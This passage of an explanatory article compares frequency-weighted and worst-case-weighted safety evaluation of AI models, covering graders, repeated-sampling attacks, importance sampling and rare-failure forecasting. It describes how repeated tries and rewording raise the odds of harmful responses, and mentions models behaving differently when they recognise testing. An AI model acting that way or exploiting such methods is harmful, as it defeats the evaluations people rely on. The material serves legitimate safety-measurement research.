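# Frequency-weighted versus worst-case-weighted safety evaluation of AI models

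## Two ways to weight a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model responds unsafely. Testers send the model harmful requests, meaning ones it could not fulfil without helping to cause harm or breaking the developer's content policy. A grader marks each response as safe or unsafe, and the testers report the share that are unsafe. Developers consult these figures before releasing a model and publish them in its system card, the safety report that accompanies it.

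The requests can be for anything from a crude insult to instructions for a biological weapon, so the overall figure depends on how much each kind of request counts. A frequency-weighted evaluation counts each kind in proportion to how often it occurs in real use. A worst-case-weighted evaluation gives most or all of the weight to the most severe requests or the strongest attackers, however rare they are. Which of two models looks safer can depend on which weighting is used.

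### From responses to a score

Testers usually sort the requests into categories, such as fraud, self-harm or weapons. For each category i they compute an unsafe-response rate uᵢ, the share of responses in that category that the grader judges unsafe. They then give each category a weight wᵢ and add up:

S = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The weights normally sum to one, and a lower S means a safer model. Reporting a single figure requires choosing weights, but it is easy to choose them by accident. Suppose a test set has forty prompts about weapons and ten about fraud, and the tester divides the number of unsafe responses by fifty. Weapons then have a weight of 0.8 and fraud 0.2, only because the test set has more weapons prompts.

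*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more formally for red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model behave unsafely. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The paper treats this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on a threat model: a criterion for success, a distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The same AI model therefore has a different probability of failing when the distribution changes.

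The rates uᵢ can go wrong before anyone weights them. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 responses, which two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, had produced under an automated attack. A human annotator found that the attack had succeeded on 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's, which is hardly a difference. One grader, the HarmBench classifier, put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, so the two graders disagreed about which model was safer. The moderation tool had flagged refusals that happened to mention bombs, and the HarmBench classifier had missed a good deal of fake news. (The other six graders placed the models within a point of each other, so this was not chaos.)

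The number of attempts also affects the risk. If a request draws an unsafe response 1% of the time, someone who sends it 392 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison had counted the best of 392 responses for one attack method but only a single response for its rival, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. An ordinary user mostly tries once, while a determined attacker can keep trying, so a rate based on single attempts already reflects the ordinary user's risk more than the attacker's chance of success.

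Many reports give a refusal rate instead, the share of requests in a given set that the model declines. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) distinguishes this from the unsafe-response rate, since a model can answer a harmful request harmlessly. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 80, answers 15 harmlessly and answers 5 harmfully. Its refusal rate is 80% and its unsafe-response rate is 5%. Among the requests it answered, the harmful share is 25%. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% gives 20%, four times the unsafe-response rate. A high refusal rate may also include refusals of harmless prompts, which can happen when a model understands the language poorly. A model that refused everything would get a perfect S under any weights, so S should be reported with a count of false refusals (refusals of legitimate requests).

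### Five choices of weight

Most weighting schemes use two quantities, prevalence and severity. Prevalence is the share of real requests or responses that belong to a given category. Severity is how much harm follows if a model fulfils a harmful request and someone acts on the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the two, the probability and the severity of a harm.

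**Equal weights** assign 1/n to each of n categories, regardless of frequency or severity. This suits a test designed for coverage, such as the one in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), for which annotators wrote prompts across four harm categories and four severity levels. The paper states that such a collection does not estimate how common each harm is in natural traffic.

**Prevalence weights** set wᵢ equal to pᵢ, the category's share of real requests. If the shares are right and the test prompts resemble the real ones, S is the unsafe-response rate in actual use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a version for published benchmarks: multiply one minus the refusal rate by the category's prevalence. (This counts every non-refusal as a failure, with the trouble just described.)

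**Prevalence times severity** sets wᵢ equal to pᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is a numerical score for the severity of the harm. S becomes the expected harm per request, and the weights no longer sum to one. A tester can also get roughly this effect by choosing how many prompts to include for each risk. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing AI applications, allows some risks to have more prompts than others, since the difference may reflect real prevalence and severity.

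Finding sᵢ is the hard part. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 36 distinguished levels of severity, of which 14 gave a principled reason for their levels. OpenAI's scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) has four grades, from negligible to high, which combine the severity of an unsafe response with the likelihood of real harm. The scale ranks failures but doesn't specify how many moderate ones equal a high one. Where harm can be measured in money, failures can be compared in dollars. For copyright violations, Yu and colleagues multiplied a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the estimated share of relevant requests, the chance of legal action, the yearly number of queries on a medium-sized platform, and average damages of about $31,600. This gave a liability on the order of $10,000 a year. Using damages from the high end of the distribution, about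 $2.9 million, raises the liability roughly a hundredfold.

**The worst category alone** makes S the largest of the uᵢ. All the weight falls on whichever category the model handles worst.

**Conditional value at risk**, a measure from finance, is the mean loss in the worst few percent of cases. A tester assigns each response a loss and averages, for example, the worst 5%, giving the rest a weight of zero. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied it to eleven language models and 901 socially sensitive prompts, so the tail was about 45 prompts per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean risk score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a higher tail score (3.78 against 3.50). The mean and the tail score ranked the models in the same order except for that pair, so on that test the choice of statistic changed the size of the gaps much more than the ranking.

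### Two models, opposite verdicts

A made-up example shows how much the weighting can change the ranking of models when failures are concentrated in a rare category. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are mild, 9.99% are moderate and 0.01% are catastrophic. Model A responds unsafely to 2% of mild requests, 2% of moderate ones and 30% of catastrophic ones. Model B responds unsafely more often to mild and moderate requests but much less often to catastrophic ones, with rates of 6%, 4% and 1%.

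With prevalence weights, A scores 0.9 × 2% + 0.0999 × 2% + 0.0001 × 30%, or about 2.0%, and B scores about 5.8%. The catastrophic category contributes 0.003 percentage points to A's score. If A had failed on every catastrophic request, its score would still round to 2.0%.

Weighting the categories equally reverses the order, with failure rates of 11.3% for A and 3.7% for B. Comparing each model's worst category also reverses it, with 30% for A and 6% for B. But B's worst category is the mild one, so this compares A's failures on catastrophic requests with B's failures on mild ones. An evaluator who cares about catastrophe would do better to put all the weight on the most severe category, where A fails on 30% of requests and B on 1%.

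Now add severities: 1 for a mild harm, 10 for a moderate one and s for a catastrophe. The expected harm per request is

- for A, 0.03798 + 0.00003s
- for B, 0.09396 + 0.000001s

The two are equal at s ≈ 1,930. Below that, A is the safer model, and above it B is.

Conditional value at risk depends on both s and how much of the tail the evaluator considers. Here the loss is the severity if the model responds unsafely and zero otherwise. B wins when s exceeds about 1,650 if the evaluator considers the worst 5% of requests, about 620 for the worst 1%, and 10 for the worst 0.1%. In the last case, B wins whenever a catastrophe is worse than a moderate harm. Narrowing the tail moves the measure from something close to expected harm towards pure worst-case weighting.

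| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.3% | 3.7% | B |
| Prevalence | 2.0% | 5.8% | A |
| Prevalence × severity, s = 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.095 | A |
| Prevalence × severity, s = 10,000 | 0.338 | 0.104 | B |
| Worst category | 30% | 6% | B |
| Mean loss in worst 5%, s = 1,000 | 1.36 | 1.74 | A |
| Mean loss in worst 1%, s = 1,000 | 5.80 | 4.70 | B |

### What is fact here and what is value

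Two people can agree on every unsafe-response rate in the example and still disagree about which model to release. They may disagree partly about prevalence, which is a matter of fact. If catastrophic requests make up 0.1% of harmful requests instead of 0.01%, the flipping point drops from 1,930 to about 190. If they make up 0.001%, it rises to about 19,300. The product of the catastrophic share and s has to exceed about 0.19 for B to win. Better data on real requests could in principle settle this part of the disagreement.

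Traffic data alone can't settle s. It depends partly on facts, such as how many people a weapon would hurt and whether the model's answer would help anyone build it. But it also depends on value judgments about how many cases of harassment equal one mass poisoning, and whether to accept any exchange rate between them. Someone who thinks that certain irreversible harms outweigh any number of small ones will reject every finite s and use worst-case weighting instead.

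A modest-looking severity scale can strongly favor one weighting over the other. For a trial benchmark on adolescent mental health, Yu and colleagues had experts convert four levels of need into the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top level counts ten times as much as the lowest nonzero level. That range may be reasonable within mental health, but applied to models A and B it would give the catastrophic category almost no influence, making the evaluation frequency-weighted in effect.

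### The case for matching real use

The argument for frequency weighting rests on ecological validity, meaning how well tests match real use. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues object that current evaluations often measure behaviour on "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", made up of prompts that testers wrote or selected because they tend to produce failures. A 20% failure rate on such prompts proves that the failures exist, but gives little idea of how many users will encounter one or whether the next model will do better or worse in real use. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

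Yu and colleagues similarly object that comparing refusal rates directly treats all harm categories as equally common, when the number of real requests varies between categories by orders of magnitude. On this view, a developer who trusts unweighted results may spend months on a very rare failure and overlook one that thousands of people encounter every day.

This approach needs a good, recent record of what people ask. Williams and colleagues warn that new tools, world events or a more capable model can change how people use a service, so that past conversations no longer represent future ones.

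### The case for the worst case

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research must bound the worst outcomes, because a good average can conceal them when a few events account for most of the harm. In that situation, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the 99.9% score. Navaie uses commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, only as an analogy. AI has no comparable accident statistics and no settled list of ways to fail, so there would be little evidence to support a similar numerical target.

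*NLG Evaluation* (2026), a review of how researchers test text-generating systems, says that a representative sample is enough to judge average performance, but that judging safety means looking for misbehaviour everywhere, including in edge cases that are hard to predict. The scale of deployment makes this harder. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that developers may test a system on thousands or even millions of inputs before it receives billions in use. If real use contains a rare kind of input that the test lacked, forecasts of misbehaviour based on the test will tend to be too low.

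Fixed prevalence weights also don't account for how a model's behavior can change the requests it receives. People who intend serious harm can look for the category where a model is weak. If they learned that model A complied with 30% of catastrophic requests, the share of such requests might rise above 0.01%. Or they may avoid monitored services and run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. Their requests would then be missing from the developer's logs, and a category with an observed prevalence of zero has no effect on a prevalence-weighted score.

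Worst-case testing has its own measurement problem, because nobody knows when the search for failures is finished. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can cover the inputs a general-purpose system might receive. A higher failure rate may mean a weaker model or a more inventive team of testers. Chouldechova and colleagues value red-teaming for showing that particular failures can happen, but they doubt many of the comparisons people draw from its attack success rates.

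OpenAI uses both kinds of test, for different risks. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave. OpenAI recommends this method for risks likely to appear in ordinary traffic, and traditional evaluations for rare but severe ones. It does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Catastrophic failures by models A and B could be rarer than that. If one message in a hundred were harmful, catastrophic requests would make up one message in a million, and A would fail on three of those requests in every ten million messages. A replay of a million messages would more likely than not contain no catastrophic failure by either model.

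## Statistical theory: how rare failures are estimated

When a model produces no catastrophic failures in n test messages, testers can still estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose each message has the same small probability p of producing a failure, independently of the others. The chance that n messages produce none is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A million test messages without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about three in a million with 95% confidence, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion messages.

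Failures much rarer than 1/n usually don't appear in a sample of n conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a service with a billion conversations would have about a hundred such failures.

Measuring a rate takes more data than bounding it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability p turns up on average once per 1/p ordinary responses, and one occurrence is too few for a good estimate. To measure a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10%, a tester needs around 100 failures, which takes about 100 million responses. The grader's mistakes also matter more as failures get rarer. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a million responses will produce around 100 false alarms and, on average, one real failure. People can recheck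 the flagged responses, but nobody will recheck the other 999,900, so any failures the grader misses will go undetected. If it misses half of the real failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to convert test results into failures at deployment scale. The paper presents it as a first-order approximation, which leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour.

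### One attacker, many tries

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of requests works when failures fall on users at random. Suppose a harmful request draws an unsafe response with probability p = 0.0001. If 10,000 people each send it once, on average one of them gets an unsafe response, quite possibly someone who was only curious. If a single attacker sends it 10,000 times, the expected number of unsafe responses is still one, but it goes to someone who intends to use it. The attacker's chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is about 63% for 10,000 tries and 95% for 30,000. A frequency-weighted score would be 0.01% in all these cases.

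To show that an attacker is unlikely to succeed, a tester needs many more tries than the attacker has. If a tester gets n clean responses to a request, the failure probability p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. But if p were equal to that bound, an attacker with n tries would succeed 95% of the time. To hold an attacker with 10,000 tries to a 1% chance of success, p has to be below about one in a million, and establishing that takes three million clean responses. The tester therefore needs 300 times as many tries as the attacker, for every request that matters.

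The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that the tries are independent. A monitored service can suspend an account after fifty suspicious requests, which makes k much smaller. An attacker can reword the request, which may make p much larger. An average p of 0.0001 could mean that every phrasing works once in 10,000 tries, or that one phrasing in 10,000 works every time. In the second case, repeating a failed phrasing is useless, but anyone who finds the working one can share it.

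### An older dispute about testing software

Software engineers argued over frequency weighting long before chatbots existed. The software engineer John Musa developed the operational profile, which assigns each operation of a program the probability that a user will perform it. In operational testing, testers draw inputs with these probabilities, so the share of tests that fail estimates the failure rate in use. The alternative is debug testing, in which testers choose inputs that they expect to break the program.

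Operational testing takes too long to confirm the very low failure rates required of aircraft and other life-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours. One test machine would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure, and 10,000 machines running in parallel would take 114 years.

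Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Language models can be tested faster than flight computers, because a developer can run a million conversations at once, whereas a flight computer handles inputs in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But faster testing doesn't reduce the number of tests needed for a given number of uses. To show with 95% confidence that a billion uses will bring fewer than one failure on average, a developer needs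 three billion tests without a failure, and a grader reliable enough to judge them.

Other specialists set slightly different limits on what can be claimed about software reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that this is unlikely to be practical in all such cases.

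Testers do more than estimate reliability, since most tests also lead to repairs. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) asked which kind of testing leaves a program more reliable after programmers fix the problems found. The subject was contentious at the time. The Cleanroom development method used almost no debug testing, and a prominent critic said it created false confidence.

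Their model groups the inputs that make a program fail into failure regions, each of which a single fix removes. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, the chance that an ordinary use falls into it, and a detection rate dᵢ, the chance that a debug test does. A region survives T debug tests with probability (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ and T operational tests with probability (1 − qᵢ)ᵀ. The expected failure rate of the repaired program is therefore

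- after debug testing, the sum over all regions of qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ
- after operational testing, the sum over all regions of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ

With a single region, debug testing improves reliability more whenever d is greater than q, that is, whenever tests chosen on the tester's hunches are more likely than ordinary use to trigger the fault. With many regions, it is certain to improve reliability more if its detection rate is higher for every region, which is a demanding condition. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers keep finding failures that almost never occur in use and keep missing the one that does, so they find more bugs but users notice no difference. A red team that collects hundreds of exotic jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) could be in the same position if the aim is to reduce the number of unsafe responses that users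 see.

The number of tests matters too. In one of the paper's examples, a program has 20 failure regions. The largest causes one failure per 1,000 uses and the others one per 10,000 each, so the program starts with a failure rate of 0.0029. Debug testers split their tests evenly among 20 categories of input. A test in the right category hits the large region 5% of the time, but a small one only once in 100,000 tests. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves a failure rate of 0.00226 and operational testing 0.00250. The two rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.0007, while debug testing is still at 0.0019 because all nineteen small regions remain.

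A related result applies when testers have a fixed total detection rate to distribute among the regions. If they can run only one test, they should assign the whole rate to the most frequent failure. As the number of tests grows, the best distribution approaches an equal split. So even someone who cares only about frequency has a reason to spread a large set of tests more evenly than real traffic would.

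All of this leaves out severity. Frankl and colleagues measure a bug's importance only by how often it causes failures. They acknowledge this and add that their results could be applied separately to each level of severity. One could also multiply each term by a severity sᵢ. If a region has a failure rate of one in a billion and a very large s, a million operational tests have a 0.1% chance of hitting it, so its term hardly shrinks. Only a targeted search can reduce it much. Frankl and colleagues similarly conclude that debug testing is the only approach with some hope of improving software that is already extremely reliable, but that it can't demonstrate how reliable the result is.

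This is a good argument for using both methods, and later work, such as Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo's *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (2013), combines them. The 1998 model assumes that each fix removes its whole region and adds no new failures, but retraining a language model is much less precise and may leave half the region in place.

### Oversampling the rare cases and reweighting

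A developer does not always need two separate test sets. One set full of rare, severe requests can also produce a frequency-weighted rate, provided that the testers know how likely each request was to get into it. The simplest way to arrange this is stratified sampling:

1. Sort the logged requests into groups, or strata, and record each group's share of real traffic.
2. Draw a random sample from each stratum, taking far more from the rare ones than their share would justify.
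3. Run the model on the sample and count the failures.
4. Give each request a weight equal to its stratum's share of traffic divided by its stratum's share of the sample.
5. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the size of the sample.

Take the imaginary model A from the previous section, which failed on 2% of mild, 2% of moderate and 30% of catastrophic requests. With a budget of 10,000 requests, the expected results might look like this:

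| Stratum | Share of harmful requests | Number tested | Failures | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 4,000 | 80 | 2.25 |
| Moderate | 9.99% | 3,000 | 60 | 0.333 |
| Catastrophic | 0.01% | 3,000 | 900 | 0.000333 |

The raw failure rate is 10.4%, which almost entirely reflects the make-up of the test set. The weighted failures add up to about 200, and dividing by 10,000 gives 2.0%, the same prevalence-weighted score as before. The same run gives a failure rate of 30% on catastrophic requests, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. An ordinary random sample of 10,000 would have contained about one catastrophic request, but it would have measured the overall score more precisely, with a standard error of 0.14 points instead of 0.20.

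A developer would need about 30 million logged harmful requests to find 3,000 catastrophic ones at that rate, and an efficient way to sort them. The sorting needn't be perfect. A catastrophic request misplaced in the mild stratum makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because testers may still draw that request, and it then carries the mild stratum's weight.

OpenAI's sampling method LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth grading for safety. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, and a logistic classifier turns that list into a probability with very little computation. A reasoning model classifies text more accurately but takes far too much computation to run on every message, so it makes sense to narrow the selection with a classifier first.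 If the sampler stores the probability with which it picked each conversation, testers can reweight the sample to estimate a rate for all traffic. Otherwise they have a useful collection of hard cases but can't estimate frequencies from it. Prompts that a red team wrote by hand have the same problem, since nobody knows how likely a user was to send them.

Importance sampling extends the idea from groups to single items. Let p(x) be the probability of an item x in real use and q(x) its probability under some other distribution that produces failures more often. Then

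probability of failure under p = average, over items drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) × [1 if x is a failure, otherwise 0]

The ratio p(x)/q(x) corrects for the oversampling. In the stratified example, it was constant within each stratum. The estimate is unbiased for any q that can produce every failure that p can. A badly chosen q still gives poor estimates, because a few very large weights may dominate the result.

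Testing a method for estimating rare failures requires cases where the true probability is known. To get such cases, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used small language models of one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal strings and jumbled Spanish, and measured how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) was the model's top prediction. More than four billion runs per model and text type gave them the true probabilities, and they kept tokens with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

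Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that used the model's gradients to favour inputs likely to produce the target token. Two others fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or its output scores and extrapolated into the tail, without searching for such inputs. Importance sampling did best, and the cruder extrapolation method was barely better than guessing the same constant every time.

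Red-teamers search for inputs that trigger rare outputs, and Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if one can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x). This is hard to do outside the laboratory, where nobody has an exact formula for the probability of a user's message. The method also depends on the search succeeding. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero, even though one can estimate the probability by treating the hash as random.

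Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens, which gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for such zeros by fitting a correction to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu instead used multilevel splitting, which breaks an unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps. An event with a probability of one in a million might become six steps of about one in ten. The sampler estimates the probability of each step from the cases that passed the previous one, then multiplies these probabilities.

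Parulekar and Liu's method generally beat the best of the older extrapolation methods when an underestimate and an overestimate of the same size were about equally bad. The older method, which tends to overestimate, did better when underestimates were much worse. Parulekar and Liu conclude that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that errs on the high side. Choosing an estimation method therefore requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even before anyone weights the categories.

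### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for the same input. A chatbot normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. Each model responded to every query once using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times using random sampling. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

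| Model | Queries with a harmful response, one greedy response each | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On a standard test, four of these models look almost equally safe, but after 10,000 tries the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B is 56 points. Rankings can also reverse. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per query. A safety ranking based on users who ask once therefore does not always hold for attackers who ask repeatedly.

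Some of the increase could come from the judge's errors, since each additional response is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, 63% of the queries that a model always refused would show at least one "harmful" response after 10,000 responses. Olmo's result makes it unlikely that the judge errs that often. Even if false alarms explained all of Olmo's 17.9%, the judge would be wrong only about once in 50,000 responses. If its error rate is similar on the other models, most of Llama's 74% is real.

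Few testers can generate 10,000 responses to every query, so Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the responses. This required a model similar to the original that gives unsafe responses more often. To make one, they took the average difference between the original's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations during generation. To bring this unsafe model closer to the original, some settings blended the two models' word probabilities, and others switched to the original after the first few tokens. The more alike the two models are, the less the importance weights vary and the steadier the estimate. They chose the best combination of settings by searching on a tenth of the queries.

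The reweighting works as before. Suppose the unsafe model writes a certain harmful answer with probability 0.2 and the original model writes it with probability 0.00002. Each appearance in the unsafe model's samples then counts as 0.0001 of a failure, the ratio of the two probabilities. If the answer appears 100 times in 500 samples, the total is 0.01, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's probability of 0.00002.

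On the benchmark, these estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would most likely find no harmful responses. But the brute-force figures used for checking came from 10,000 responses per query, so they can't confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000. For one query, the paper gives Phi-4 a harm probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which rests on the theory alone. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers of commercial systems don't have.

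Because each estimate took little compute, Angell and colleagues could also test the effect of wording. They had a chatbot reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, with no attempt to trick the model. The rewording often shifted the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, which isn't typical, the chance was 19%. At that rate, five tries succeed about 65% of the time. An attacker who varies the wording may need a few dozen tries, whereas the repeated-tries formula would predict a million if p stayed at its original value.

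Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the computation further. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model. It starts many responses and periodically shifts sampling toward the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare event.

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) describes a method that blends a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version of it that no longer tends to refuse. The method measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several mixing ratios, then extrapolates to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the blend approaches the original. The method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling and outperformed importance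 sampling. However, the task was to separate prompts that succeed at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never do, which is easier than estimating the probability accurately.

A reader of their post raised an objection that applies to any method that uses an unsafe model as a stand-in for the original. Suppose the unsafe model calls people "numbskull", while the original rarely insults anyone but usually says "buffoon" when it does. Mixing in more of the unsafe model makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the extrapolation misses the insult the original is more likely to use. In theory, blending the models gives every response some chance of appearing, but a few hundred samples may still not include "buffoon".

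### From prompts tested to prompts not yet seen

Knowing the precise failure probability of each of 300 queries isn't enough to tell what will happen with the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from a small sample of queries to a larger one. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a test of 1,000 queries yields no failure, some queries will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest helps predict failures in larger samples.

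For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the paper forecasts three quantities:

- the worst-query risk, which is the largest of the pᵢ
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose pᵢ exceeds some threshold
- the aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the repeated-tries formula with a different probability for each try

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). If the tail has a common shape, the Gumbel distribution, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

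Suppose, as a made-up example, that the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in a thousand 10⁻⁴. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Here it halves, so the worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of 10⁻² and the worst in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. Someone who tested only a hundred queries and counted failures would almost certainly have seen none.

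The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

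Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. Angell and colleagues fill part of this gap by using their own estimates of harm probability for 30% of their reworded queries to predict how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be, with good results.

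Jones and colleagues contrast forecasting with direct searches for failures. A search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and it can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Forecasting avoids the first problem, but only by assuming that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption held in the experiments because one prompted model wrote both sets of queries. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. A forecast from 1,000 clumsy jailbreaks to 100,000 assumes that the rest will be similarly clumsy, and one good jailbreak could make it irrelevant.

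### What the logs leave out

A request that never appears in the logs has p(x) = 0, so reweighting gives it zero weight, however often the model fails on it in tests.

The 3/n bound only partly solves this problem, because a category that is absent from n logged requests may still have a share of up to 3/n. Suppose a category is absent from a million logged harmful requests, the model fails on 30% of the requests that testers write for it, and each failure is as bad as 100,000 mild harms. The category could then add as much as 0.000003 × 0.3 × 100,000 = 0.09 to the expected harm per request, which is more than twice the combined contribution of model A's mild and moderate failures. A category that never appears in a million requests could therefore still be the most important one. The bound also applies only to the service and period that the logs cover, so it doesn't limit the category's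 share of requests to open-weight models or of next year's requests.

Wu and Hilton suggest handling missing data by defining an input distribution "wide enough" to give every possible input some probability. They were considering a model that behaves well in training and badly after release, so records of its past behaviour would not reveal the problem. Under such a distribution, every input has a nonzero weight, but the weights no longer describe what people actually ask, and someone has to decide how much to count requests that never appear in the logs. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be very demanding to prevent false alarms.

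## What harmful requests to chatbots look like in practice

Frequency-weighted evaluation requires a record of what people ask chatbots. Companies keep most of these records private, but researchers have published two large ones. Harmful requests make up a small share of both, and most of the messages that an automated filter flags are sexual.

### Two public logs

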